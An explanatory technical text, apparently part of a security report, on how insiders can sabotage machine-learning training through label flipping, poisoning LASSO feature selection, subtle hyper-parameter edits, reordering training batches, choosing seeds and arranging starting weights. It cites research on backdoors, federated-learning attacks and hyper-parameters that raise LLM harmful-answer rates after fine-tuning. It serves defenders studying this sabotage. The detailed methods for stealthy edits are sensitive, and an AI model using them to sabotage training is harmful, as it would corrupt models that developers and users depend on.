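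The random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, barely changed. Its small ups and downs are about what chance would produce with 2,000 test images and a single run. But a random forest that resists random flips can still be vulnerable to a targeted one. Alparslan also attacked random forests trained on the poisoned tables, and a mislabelled copy reversed the chosen prediction almost every time. A likely reason is that each tree usually trains on a random sample containing about 63% of the records, so the false copy reaches a majority of the trees. In each of those trees, the target ends up in the same leaf as the copy.

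Tabular foundation models also tolerate a fair number of scattered errors. When Nassiri and colleagues relabelled malicious traffic as benign in 5% of the context, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL both stayed above 99% accuracy. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 reached 98.9%, but TabICL fell to 88.2%, with large differences between runs.

An attacker can also bias a model against one group by flipping only that group's labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called FLIP that creates a backdoor through labels alone. More often, the attacker changes both the example and its label. Khan and Abusaqer did this by putting a small white square on 5% of the training images and relabelling them. All three classifiers then gave the attacker's label to at least 96% of the test images with the square, while their accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

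### Where the flipped labels lie

Wrong labels near the decision boundary, the line at which a model switches from one answer to the other, can do more harm than the same number scattered at random. For example, a spam filter might have to learn a cut-off from the labels on 20 messages, the first with one link, the second with two, and so on up to 20. Messages with up to 10 links are legitimate and the rest are spam.

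One filter picks the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on its training labels, taking the most central one if several tie. The other counts spam as +1 and legitimate mail as −1, fits a straight line by least squares, and puts the cut-off where the line crosses zero. Both set the cut-off at 10.5 when trained on correct labels. The table shows how many true labels each filter gets wrong after an attacker flips three training labels.

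| Flipped labels | Fewest-mistakes filter | Least-squares filter |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random (average of all 1,140 choices) | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 11, 12 and 13 links | 3 | 2 |
| 13, 14 and 15 links | 5 | 3 |
| 18, 19 and 20 links | 0 | 4 |

With false labels on 11, 12 and 13, the first filter can match every label by moving its cut-off to 13.5. False labels on 18, 19 and 20 don't move the cut-off, because raising it above 20 would fix three mistakes and create seven. But they do affect least squares, because distant points strongly influence the slope of a straight line. These three labels flatten the line and move the cut-off to about 14.6.

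Flips next to the boundary do more damage than random ones in both columns, but they aren't the most damaging choice in either. Experimental results are similarly mixed. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) compared flipping the labels nearest the boundary, those farthest from it, random labels, and sets that a search program chose for their combined effect. Finding the most damaging set is computationally intractable in general, so the search only approximates it. On most of five real datasets, with 20% of the labels flipped, the searched sets pushed the error rate to almost 50%, while the three simple strategies hardly reached 30%. Flipping the farthest labels worked rather well against SVMs with a straight boundary but poorly against those with a curved one.

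Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise*, explain why evenly spread errors are so easy to survive. If a message's true probability of being spam is p, and a share ε of all labels is flipped at random, the probability that its label will say "spam" is

> p′ = p × (1 − 2ε) + ε

For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, p′ is 0.74. The correct class is still the more likely one, though by a smaller margin, and remains so until ε reaches 50%. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, the limit is 90%. These limits assume an ideal classifier that knows the probabilities exactly. Real models learn from limited data, which is why the linear models in Khan and Abusaqer's test lost about 5 to 7 percentage points when ε was only 20%.

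The protection disappears when errors concentrate in one region, because the false labels can form a local majority there. In Oyen and colleagues' tests with a small neural network, flipping labels far from the true boundary did the most damage and lowered accuracy substantially even at rates of 10% or 20%. *BadLabel* (2023) similarly says that wrong labels near the boundary shift it without ruining the learning, while clusters of wrong labels far from it can teach the model a complicated and false boundary.

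Labels flipped far from the decision boundary are easier to spot because they differ from those of their neighbours, as when a message labelled legitimate is surrounded by spam. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes correcting suspicious labels by a vote of the nearest examples. Near the boundary, correctly labelled neighbours often belong to different classes, so the vote is less reliable and may change correct labels.

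### How the LASSO chooses features

Developers often leave feature selection to a program, and a popular one is the LASSO (short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"). It fits a linear model while charging for every weight:

> minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ½ (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here xᵢ holds the features of record i, yᵢ is its label as a number, w holds the weights, b is the constant and n is the number of records. The hyper-parameter λ controls the strength of the penalty on the weights. Any feature with a weight of exactly zero drops out of the model.

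A case with one feature shows where the zeros come from. Leave out the constant, scale the feature so that the average of x² is 1, and let c be the average of x × y, which measures how closely the feature follows the label. Apart from a fixed amount, the objective is then

> ½w² − c × w + λ × |w|

Moving w slightly from 0 in the direction of c reduces the error at a rate of |c| and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. If |c| is no greater than λ, the move doesn't lower the sum of the two, so the weight stays at zero. Otherwise, for a positive c, the best weight is c − λ.

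Ridge regression, a related method, uses the penalty ½λw² instead. This penalty is tiny near zero, so the weight shrinks to c / (1 + λ) but doesn't reach zero. With c = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, ridge gives a weight of 0.045 and the LASSO gives 0. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

### Poisoning the choice

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked all three methods in a detector of malicious PDF files. They collected 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files and counted how often each of 114 keywords occurred in each file. They averaged the results of five runs, each with 300 training files and 5,000 test files. The attacker adjusted the keyword counts of up to 75 files step by step to make the resulting model as inaccurate as possible, then added these files to the training set, where they made up as much as 20% of the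 total.

With 20% poisoned data, the LASSO's error rate rose from 2% to 20%. Ridge and the elastic net did slightly better. Randomly copied files with flipped labels did much less damage than the calculated ones. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had never seen the real training set and used a similar one.

The choice of features collapsed much earlier than the accuracy. The researchers measured it with an index that compares the k top features chosen with and without poison:

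> I = (r × d − k²) / (k × (d − k))

The index measures how much two feature selections overlap. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they share only as many features as expected by chance. Two random selections of 30 features out of 114, for example, would share about 8. With less than 5% poisoning, the index for the LASSO was already close to zero.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can "almost arbitrarily control feature selection". That claim goes further than their experiment, in which the attacker maximised errors and did not try to get any particular feature chosen. An index of zero means that the new selection overlaps with the old one no more than chance would produce. Feature selection is also unstable on training sets this small, even without an attack.

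Steering the choice is possible, though, at least when two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose a filter has 100 training messages, half of them spam, and two features that are each +1 or −1:

- A is +1 if the sender's domain is new.
- B is +1 if the message is not marked as a reply.

Features A and B both point to spam. Of 100 messages, A matches the label in 90 and B in 89. Both are wrong on the same ten messages, and B alone is wrong on one more. The average of A × label is 0.80, that of B × label is 0.78, and that of A × B is 0.98. With λ = 0.2 and no constant, the LASSO gives A a weight of 0.80 − 0.2 = 0.6. B would get a weight only if what it still adds exceeded λ, but it adds 0.78 − 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.192, so the LASSO drops it.

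Now an attacker gets four messages into the training set. Two are spam from old domains, not marked as replies, and two are legitimate replies from new domains. In all four, A suggests the wrong label and B the right one. The three averages become 0.731, 0.788 and 0.904. B gets a weight of 0.588. A adds only 0.731 − 0.904 × 0.588 = 0.199, so it drops out.

All four labels are true, so checking them would not reveal the tampering. The filter's accuracy on the original 100 messages falls only from 90% to 89%. But a spammer who once needed an old domain to get past the filter now only has to mark each message as a reply, which is free.

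### Making the choice more robust

Xiao and colleagues left defences to future work and suggested robust versions of the LASSO. One of these, by Nguyen and Tran (2013), gives every record its own error term and penalises the terms so that most stay at zero. This prevents a few badly wrong labels from distorting the weights. For poisoned regression, Jagielski and colleagues (2018) later proposed repeatedly refitting the model to only the records with the smallest errors.

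Both methods look for records that fit badly, but the four poisoned messages above fit better than some honest ones. Once the LASSO has switched to B, its prediction is off by only 0.41 for each poisoned message, compared with 1.59 for each of the eleven honest messages where B points to the wrong class. Trimming the records with the largest errors at that point would remove honest messages and keep the poisoned ones. Keeping more features is a simpler precaution. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge held up better partly because it spreads weight over many features, so each training example has less influence on the choice of features. In the example, a filter that used both A and B would force the spammer to fake both.

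### One value, many models

Large organisations often compute a feature once and keep it in a shared database called a feature store. For example, the age of a sender's domain might feed the spam filter, a phishing detector and a system that scores new accounts for fraud. This saves work and keeps the models consistent, but one false value reaches all of them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an attacker with power over one component also has influence, usually weaker, over everything that depends on it.

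Suppose the store lists a three-day-old domain as 3,000 days old, and the spam filter subtracts 0.001 from a message's log-odds of being spam for each day of the domain's age. The filter now gives a message a 31% chance of being spam when it should have given 90%. The phishing detector and the fraud system receive the same false age, and their weights determine how much their outputs change. The teams that run these systems would find nothing wrong in their own code or configuration.

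Feature stores usually keep past values for training separately from current values for live predictions. If an insider alters only the past values, models train on false values and then make predictions from true ones. The store may later recompute the past values and erase the error, but every model trained in the meantime remains affected until someone retrains it. To find those models, the organisation needs a record of which version of each feature each training run used.

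## What can an insider do by changing hyper-parameters?

An insider can damage a model without touching the data by changing the learning rate or another number in the configuration file. A large change usually ruins the training run, and the developers start again. A smaller change can slightly reduce the model's quality or make it more vulnerable to data poisoned by someone else, and both effects are easier to miss.

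### The learning rate

A model with a single parameter w shows why the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step, can be too high. Let its loss be ½λw², where λ is the curvature, a measure of how steeply the loss rises on either side of the best value, w = 0. The gradient is λw, so one step of gradient descent gives

> new w = w − η × λw = (1 − ηλ) × w

Every step multiplies w by the same number, and w shrinks only if that number lies between −1 and 1. With λ = 10, η must therefore stay below 0.2. At η = 0.19 the multiplier is −0.9, so w changes sign at each step but gets closer to zero, and after 50 steps it is down to 0.5% of its starting value. At η = 0.21 the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps w has grown 117-fold.

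Learning rates that are too low are harder to notice than rates that are too high. At η = 0.001 the loss falls at every step, but after 50 steps w is still at 61% of its starting value. If the run ends there, the developers get an undertrained model, even though the run looked normal throughout.

Real networks have many parameters and a curvature that changes during training, so nobody knows the exact limit in advance, and developers try several learning rates. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a language model with 85 million parameters, trained with one of the vocabularies tested, had its lowest loss, 3.114, at a learning rate of 0.0012. Doubling that rate gave 3.135 and halving it gave 3.163, both less than 2% higher. An eighth of the rate gave 3.461, which is a serious loss of quality because the probability the model typically gives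 to the correct next word or word piece is about 29% lower than at the best rate.

Small changes to the learning rate near its best value barely affect the loss, because the loss there grows with the square of the error. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), an estimate of the best rate that was 4.1% off changed the loss by only 0.04%. An edit that small does almost no harm, so it is nearly impossible to detect from the model's quality.

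A reviewer can't judge a larger edit by its size alone, because the damage depends on where the original setting was. In *Learning Less Is More* (2026), halving the rate for a model with 270 million parameters raised the final loss from 3.290 to 3.447, three times the increase in the smaller model. In *PLUM* (2025), a study of language models that recommend items to users, halving the rate made no statistically significant difference in a pilot run, but doubling it made the results substantially worse.

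Most runs also change the learning rate on a schedule, for example by lowering it towards the end, and an insider could edit the schedule partway through. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments that halved or doubled the rate in the middle of training two small language models. After the doubling, training steps at first tended to raise the loss. The models recovered and finished with a lower validation loss than those whose rate stayed the same or was halved, so a developer who looked only at the final result would have seen an improvement.

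### Regularisation

Regularisation, such as the penalties in the LASSO and ridge regression, keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. With one feature x and a label y, ridge regression minimises

> ½ Σ(y − wx)² + ½λw²

where λ is now the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

> w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

Suppose that Σx² = 100 and Σxy = 80. Without a penalty, the weight w is 80/100 = 0.8. An insider who raises the penalty λ from 0 to 100 reduces the weight to 80/200 = 0.4. If a spam filter flags messages when wx exceeds 0.5, it now flags a message only when x exceeds 1.25, up from 0.625.

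The insider may not have to edit λ to change the penalty. This formula adds up the errors, but some programs average them, as in the LASSO formula given earlier. With 100 records, λ = 1 gives a weight of 0.79 in a program that adds and 0.4 in one that averages. An insider can switch the code from adding to averaging by changing one word. This makes the penalty 100 times as strong, and the configuration file still shows the approved λ.

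Lowering λ makes the model more sensitive to individual records. In the example, adding one poisoned record with x = 5 and y = −8 lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.32 without a penalty, and from 0.4 to 0.18 with λ = 100. The second drop is less than half as large, though the penalty had already halved the weight before the record was added.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, found the same trade-off in larger models. In a small demonstration with 16 training points per class, one well-placed false point moved an unregularised classifier's decision boundary a long way, but hardly moved it when a penalty was added. They then trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of image types, such as trousers and pullovers, and poisoned up to 35% of the 5,000 training images. Fixing λ too high reduced accuracy when there was no attack,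 while fixing it too low left the model vulnerable to poisoning.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose the regularisation strength, λ, afresh for each poisoned dataset, using 500 or 1,000 trusted images. The chosen λ rose with the amount of poison, which prevented some of the damage. They argue that Xiao and colleagues' attack on feature selection in the PDF detector appeared more damaging than it should have because λ stayed fixed. An insider could remove this protection by replacing the automatic choice with a fixed low value, without attacking the tuning process. However, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also mention earlier results by Koh and others suggesting that stronger regularisation can sometimes make outlier detectors less effective.

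### Batch size and number of epochs

The batch size is the number of examples whose gradients the program averages before it takes a step. An epoch is one pass through the training data. With 14,000 messages, a batch size of 128 gives 110 steps per epoch and one of 32 gives 438. Smaller batches make each step noisier, which can help a model generalise. But if the configuration fixes the number of steps, a smaller batch also means the model trains on less data. In *PLUM*, halving the batch size more than doubled the number of steps needed to reach similar performance.

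Too few epochs leave the model undertrained. Too many let it memorise individual examples, including wrong ones.

In language models these settings also affect safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) describes an experiment with Llama-2-7b-Chat, a model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned it for one epoch on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge its answers to harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of the answers were highly harmful. Afterwards the share depended on the settings:

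| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Someone who changed the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and the batch size from 64 to 16 would have roughly tripled the share of harmful answers without poisoning any data, and both edits look like routine tuning. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) reports a similar pattern for harmless examples picked because they were unusual. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate before levelling off, and tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20.

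The number of epochs has a less consistent effect. In the same 2023 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca gave highly harmful answers 31.8% of the time after one epoch and 23.0% after five. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites another group that found the opposite trend, and notes that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), going from one epoch to three often changed little in small models. Where compliance with harmful requests did fall, the paper suggests this was because longer fine-tuning had made the models less capable in general.

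Training for longer can also cause problems during later fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports tests on a very small model (30 million parameters) in which the same fine-tuning disturbed the model more the longer it had been pre-trained. The team that fine-tunes a model might then blame its own data for a problem caused by a setting someone else chose.

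### Gradient clipping and data filters

Gradient clipping scales any gradient larger than a threshold down to that threshold. In a batch of 100 messages, 99 honest messages might each have a gradient of +1 and a poisoned one a gradient of −50. The average is then 0.49, so the poisoned message roughly halves the step. If the program first clips each message's gradient to a size of 1, the average is 0.98. An insider who raises the threshold to 50 removes this protection, though the configuration still lists clipping as switched on.

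Clipping only the batch's average gradient takes less computation. A threshold of 1 has no effect here, because the average gradient's size, 0.49, is already below it. This kind of clipping can still stop an occasional huge gradient from disrupting training. In plain gradient descent, a threshold that is far too low shrinks nearly every step, much as a low learning rate would.

Data-filter thresholds determine which records are used to train the model. In the toy filter that averages links, an insider who raises the threshold from 20 links to 40 lets in the three poisoned messages without having to add any, and the 6-link spam then gets through. Lowering the threshold too far discards legitimate but unusual records, which may come mostly from one group of people. An insider can bias a model against a group more directly by changing class weights or decision thresholds.

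### Which changes get noticed

Developers notice a ruined run because the loss explodes or never falls, or because the finished model fails its test. Berghoff and colleagues describe ordinary development as a loop in which developers cancel a training session that falls short, adjust the conditions and start another. A saboteur who breaks a run therefore wastes time and computing power, but the broken model never reaches users.

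Software-testing research gives some idea of what a test set misses. *DeepMetis* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) used DeepCrime, a tool that deliberately puts faults into training programs, to study a classifier of handwritten digits and a program that estimates where an eye is looking. The original test sets missed some versions of several hyper-parameter faults, including a lower learning rate, a different number of epochs, added regularisation and a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps).

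By default, DeepCrime trained the sound program and the faulty one 20 times each, and counted a fault as found only if the results differed by more than chance would explain and by more than a negligible amount. For faults with an adjustable strength, it also searched for the strongest version that the test set would miss. The experiment therefore shows that such versions exist, but not that they are common. Riccio and colleagues generated new test inputs to expose the missed faults, and these inputs raised fault detection by 63% on average.

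DeepCrime imitates faults that were honest mistakes. *TensorMutation* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by the same researchers, in which DeepCrime's faults behaved more like real ones than an older tool's did. A saboteur could change the same settings but would choose the values more carefully.

Few developers can afford to train a large model 40 times to check one setting. If they train it once, they have only one test result, which is too imprecise to reveal a small loss in performance. For instance, if a setting lowered the spam filter's test score by 0.3 percentage points, the drop would be indistinguishable from the test's random variation. Unless the change is visible in the training logs, the provider has no reason to look for it.

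### Settings that decide how much poison is needed

Two detailed studies measured how hyper-parameters affect backdoors. Both were designed to help defenders, and neither tested a malicious insider who controlled the settings, so any conclusion drawn from them about what a saboteur could do is an inference.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, searched for hyper-parameter settings that make a model harder to backdoor. They measured this with the resistance point, the poisoning rate at which a backdoor gets about halfway from its weakest to its strongest effect. Defenders don't know what trigger an attacker will choose, so they tested with one that is unrealistically easy to learn, a random pattern covering 5% of the picture or text. A subtler trigger should need more poison, so the measured resistance point is a lower bound.

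They first trained 99 models to find accurate settings, then 27 more with different amounts of poison to find the resistance point. Next, they doubled the poison and trained another 360 models, looking for settings that kept the model accurate and the backdoor weak. For images, the search covered the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the optimiser, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. It also covered gradient clipping and random noise added to the gradients or labels.

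The table gives the results before and after the search for resistance. The numbers of examples are approximate, calculated from the poisoning rates and dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Poisoned examples at the resistance point |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 89.3% → 86.5% | 3 → 16 |
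| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 57.9% → 54.6% | 51 → 128 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 10 → 39 |

More realistic backdoors also became harder to plant. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel trigger needed 294 poisoned images instead of 97, and three other kinds of backdoor needed about three or four times as much poisoned data. But settings that raised the resistance point about a hundredfold also lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points.

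Going by the CIFAR-10 row, an insider who swapped the resistant settings for the accurate ones would raise the model's test score by 2.8 points and cut the number of poisoned images an accomplice needs from 16 to 3. Anyone watching only the score would see an improvement. The change would also match what most developers already do, because the less resistant settings came from an ordinary search for accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not look for settings weaker than the ordinary ones, and they excluded attacks on the training infrastructure from their study.

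They also estimated how much each setting mattered by itself on CIFAR-10. The choice of optimiser explained 36% of the variation in accuracy but only 5% of the variation in the backdoor's success. Momentum explained 1% and 7% respectively. A setting like momentum would suit a saboteur better because it affects the backdoor more than accuracy. But 7% is still small, and combinations of settings presumably explain much of the rest.

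Adding a specialised defence creates more settings to protect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list eight published defences, each with its own hyper-parameters, such as the loss threshold for isolating suspicious examples or the assumed poisoning rate. An insider could leave the defence running and change one of these numbers.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a central server combines the changes. The server also chooses the hyper-parameters and sends them to the participants. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) compared 15 earlier attack papers and found that the researchers had often chosen the honest participants' hyper-parameters ad hoc. Lachnit and Karame suspected that this made the attacks look stronger than they were.

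They tested this with 100 simulated participants, 10% of them malicious, and selected 10 participants for each round. After 1,000 rounds of honest training on CIFAR-10, the model was 86% accurate. The malicious participants then attacked for 200 rounds, and training continued for another 4,000 rounds to see how long the backdoor lasted. The researchers changed one of the honest participants' settings at a time and let the attackers vary their own. The table shows how far the highest backdoor accuracy fell, in percentage points, for four published attacks.

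| Change to the honest participants' settings | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Momentum, 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |
| Epochs per round, 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Batch size, 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | unclear |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

The figure is missing because the FCBA attack destroyed the whole model at some batch sizes. In the other three attacks, changing the batch size shifted ordinary accuracy by less than 1 point, and changing the number of epochs shifted it by less than 3. High momentum lowered it by up to 24.8 points.

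Lachnit and Karame recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that slowly decays, 10 epochs per round and a batch size of 32. With these settings and no other defence, the Chameleon attack's backdoor worked 12.3% of the time, compared with 72.3% under the original paper's settings. This was after the attackers were allowed to retune their own settings in response. Random guessing among the ten classes would succeed 10% of the time. Ordinary accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.7%. The settings reduced the A3FL attack's success less. Even against an added defence called FoolsGold, its backdoor worked 72.8% of the time, down from 95.0%, but it dropped below half strength 8 rounds after the attack ended instead of 994.

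The study assumes an honest server. A dishonest employee who controls the server could change the same settings in the other direction, for instance by telling every participant to train for 2 epochs instead of 10. The participants would comply, and the employee could say that the change saves computing time in each round. An insider could also time a drop in the learning rate to help an attack. The schedule in A3FL's original set-up was not designed as sabotage, but it cuts the honest participants' learning rate sharply to 0.002 just as the attack starts. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate at 0.02 throughout, the backdoor's accuracy after the attack fell by about 42% and the backdoor lasted up to 79% less long, though ordinary accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

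A cruder change would attract attention. When every participant picked its settings at random, the model failed to converge in four of six trials.

A higher learning rate weakened the backdoors here but strengthened them in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning test, probably because an ordinary training run applies the same learning rate to clean and poisoned examples. In federated learning, a higher rate for honest participants strengthens only their updates, which then outweigh the attacker's. An alarm triggered only by a rise in the learning rate would therefore catch the attack in fine-tuning but miss it in federated learning.

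Lachnit and Karame tested only image classifiers. A linear model of their results explained less than 20% of the variation in the backdoors' success, so the settings don't predict very precisely how well a particular attack will work.

### Experiments on malicious trainers

Researchers have long recognised that a dishonest trainer could change the hyper-parameters. *BadNets* (2017), an early demonstration of backdoors, lists the learning rate and batch size among the things a hired training service might alter, but it created its backdoor by poisoning the training images. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) separates data poisoning from "code poisoning", in which the attacker manipulates the training algorithm and leaves the data clean.

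Few experiments study malicious insiders directly, and the closest ones involve tampering with software more than with settings. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious add-on for training software that amplified the effect of poisoned examples until a single one could plant a backdoor. *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* tests how well AI models, and people working with them, can spot sabotage in nine machine-learning projects. Measuring what hyper-parameters alone can do would require giving mock saboteurs access to one configuration file, letting them weaken the model as much as they could without making it fail its usual tests, and having reviewers look for the edits.

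Such an experiment should also include backdoor detectors, because Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that how intensely a model trains on poisoned data affects how well detectors work.

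## How can the order of data, random seeds and the tuning process be manipulated?

Even with clean data and an approved configuration file, an insider can change the trained model by interfering with the order in which the program reads the examples, the random numbers it draws, or the way it chooses between candidate models.

### Why the order of batches matters

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after every batch instead of computing the gradient over the whole dataset. A single batch can give a misleading gradient, but if the program draws its batches at random, the errors tend to cancel out because the average batch gradient equals the full gradient. An attacker who chooses the order of the data can make these errors add up.

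Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and the loss on each batch is ½(w − a)². In 50 batches a is +1 and in the other 50 it is −1, so the average loss is lowest at w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves w a tenth of the way towards a. If w starts at 0 and the two kinds of batch alternate, it ends at about −0.05. If all the +1 batches come first, w rises to 0.99, then falls to −0.99 during the −1 batches. Training has still used every batch exactly once, but the first 50 have almost no effect on the final value of w.

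For just two batches, the parameter after both steps is approximately

> w₃ = w₁ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η² × h₂ × g₁

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two batches at the starting point w₁, and h₂ is the curvature of the second batch's loss. Swapping the batches leaves the middle term unchanged but turns the last one into η² × h₁ × g₂. In the example, that changes w from −0.01 to +0.01. The effect is tiny for one pair, but 100 batches contain 4,950 pairs. The effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate η, so a low rate gives some protection against this kind of attack.

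### Attacks that change only the order

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) tested how much damage an attacker can do by reordering training data. Their attacker sits between the stored data and the model, for example in the storage system or the software that draws the batches. In the basic version, the attacker can't see the model being trained. During the first epoch, they train their own small model on the data passing through, and from then on they sort the examples by how badly that model handles them.

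The table shows the test accuracy for two sets of photographs and one of news articles (AGNews). The ranges cover four different sorting rules.

| What the attacker rearranged | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| The order of whole batches | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Which examples share a batch | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

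These figures come from each model's best epoch. In the last row, the best epoch was the first, when the attacker was only observing. Afterwards, the image models did little better than guessing. Reordering whole batches did not affect the news classifier, but it lowered the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, which is more than the 15% maximum given in the paper's text.

Someone who watched only the training accuracy would also have missed the damage that reordering did to test scores. On CIFAR-10, the attacked models memorised their training data and so reached over 99% accuracy on it, compared with 95.5% for the honest model.

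When Shumailov and colleagues manipulated the data order in only the tenth epoch, the most damaging order, in which every batch contained a single class, held the model back for more than 90 epochs. A developer could accidentally create the same order by forgetting to shuffle a file sorted by class. Counting the labels in each batch would reveal this order, but an order based on loss may leave the mix of labels looking normal.

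The same paper also describes backdoors made from unaltered images. The attacker looks for ordinary training images whose combined gradient resembles the gradient that images with a trigger would produce. After ten such batches, a CIFAR-10 model assigned the attacker's label to 91% of test images with a large, flag-like trigger, compared with nearly 100% when the attacker poisoned the data in the usual way. When the attacker couldn't see the model, the rate was 49% to 68%, depending on the batch size. A trigger of nine white lines succeeded only 16% to 34% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Accuracy on images without a trigger hardly changed.

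To plant these backdoors, the attacker has to repeat some images and leave others out, not just reorder them. A developer could therefore detect them by logging how often each example reached the model. These counts would not reveal pure reordering, in which every example still appears once per epoch. To detect that, the developer has to know what the order should have been, and therefore where the random numbers came from.

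### Random seeds

A training program usually gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. That sequence can determine how the program splits the data, which examples share a batch, how it augments them and what weights the model starts with.

Developers often fix the seed so that they can repeat a run, but anyone who knows or guesses the seed can work out the starting weights and the batch order in advance. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) found in *One RNG to Rule Them All* that the popular frameworks handle seeds very differently. Keras uses a fixed piece of text by default, JAX makes the user supply a seed, and PyTorch takes one from the operating system, except on 32-bit Windows, where it uses the clock.

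An insider who may choose the seed can also train with many seeds and keep the result they like. If the spam filter's true accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the worst of 50 seeds would typically be about 0.45 points below average. The harm is small because the insider can only pick from results that chance would produce anyway, but the log would contain only an ordinary seed. Fixing the seed before the first run removes the choice.

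Tampering with the random-number generator itself gives an attacker more power. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked a method that certifies how robust a model is by adding random noise to its input many times. Their altered generator made the certificate wrong by a factor of up to 81, and the randomness tests suggested by NIST did not detect it. They attacked the certificate and not the training, but the result shows that a generator can pass standard tests after being tampered with. According to Prabhu and colleagues, none of the frameworks they studied runs its generators through a full set of such tests.

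Someone who compromises the training code can produce any of these effects without changing the data or the recorded settings. A compromised library that the code loads at run time can have similar effects.

### Harmful starting weights

Many neural networks use a rule called ReLU, under which a neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. While the output is zero, so is the gradient, and the neuron doesn't learn. If its input is negative for every training example, the neuron is called "dead".

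Rearranging the starting weights is enough to kill neurons. For example, if two neurons have two inputs each and every input is 1, weights of (0.4, −0.3) and (0.3, −0.2) give both neurons 0.1, so both can learn. If the same four weights are rearranged as (0.4, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.2), the first neuron receives 0.7 and the second receives −0.5, so the second is dead. The average and spread of the weights are the same in both arrangements.

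Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, did this to whole layers, leaving only a few neurons able to learn. They trained 50 networks with different seeds for each test. Accuracy fell from over 98% to about 50% on MNIST, from over 90% to slightly more than 50% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 65% to about 50% for a simple network on CIFAR-10. The attack needs no knowledge of the training data, but it is hard to adjust. Ten to twelve working neurons were enough for normal accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a milder version of the attack either ruined the network or only delayed its training.

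Grosse and colleagues argue that victims would struggle to find the cause because the loss curve looks unremarkable. They read the answers to 115 questions on programming forums about networks that wouldn't learn, and only four contained advice that might have exposed the attack. In most answers, people blamed a bug, the data or the model's design.

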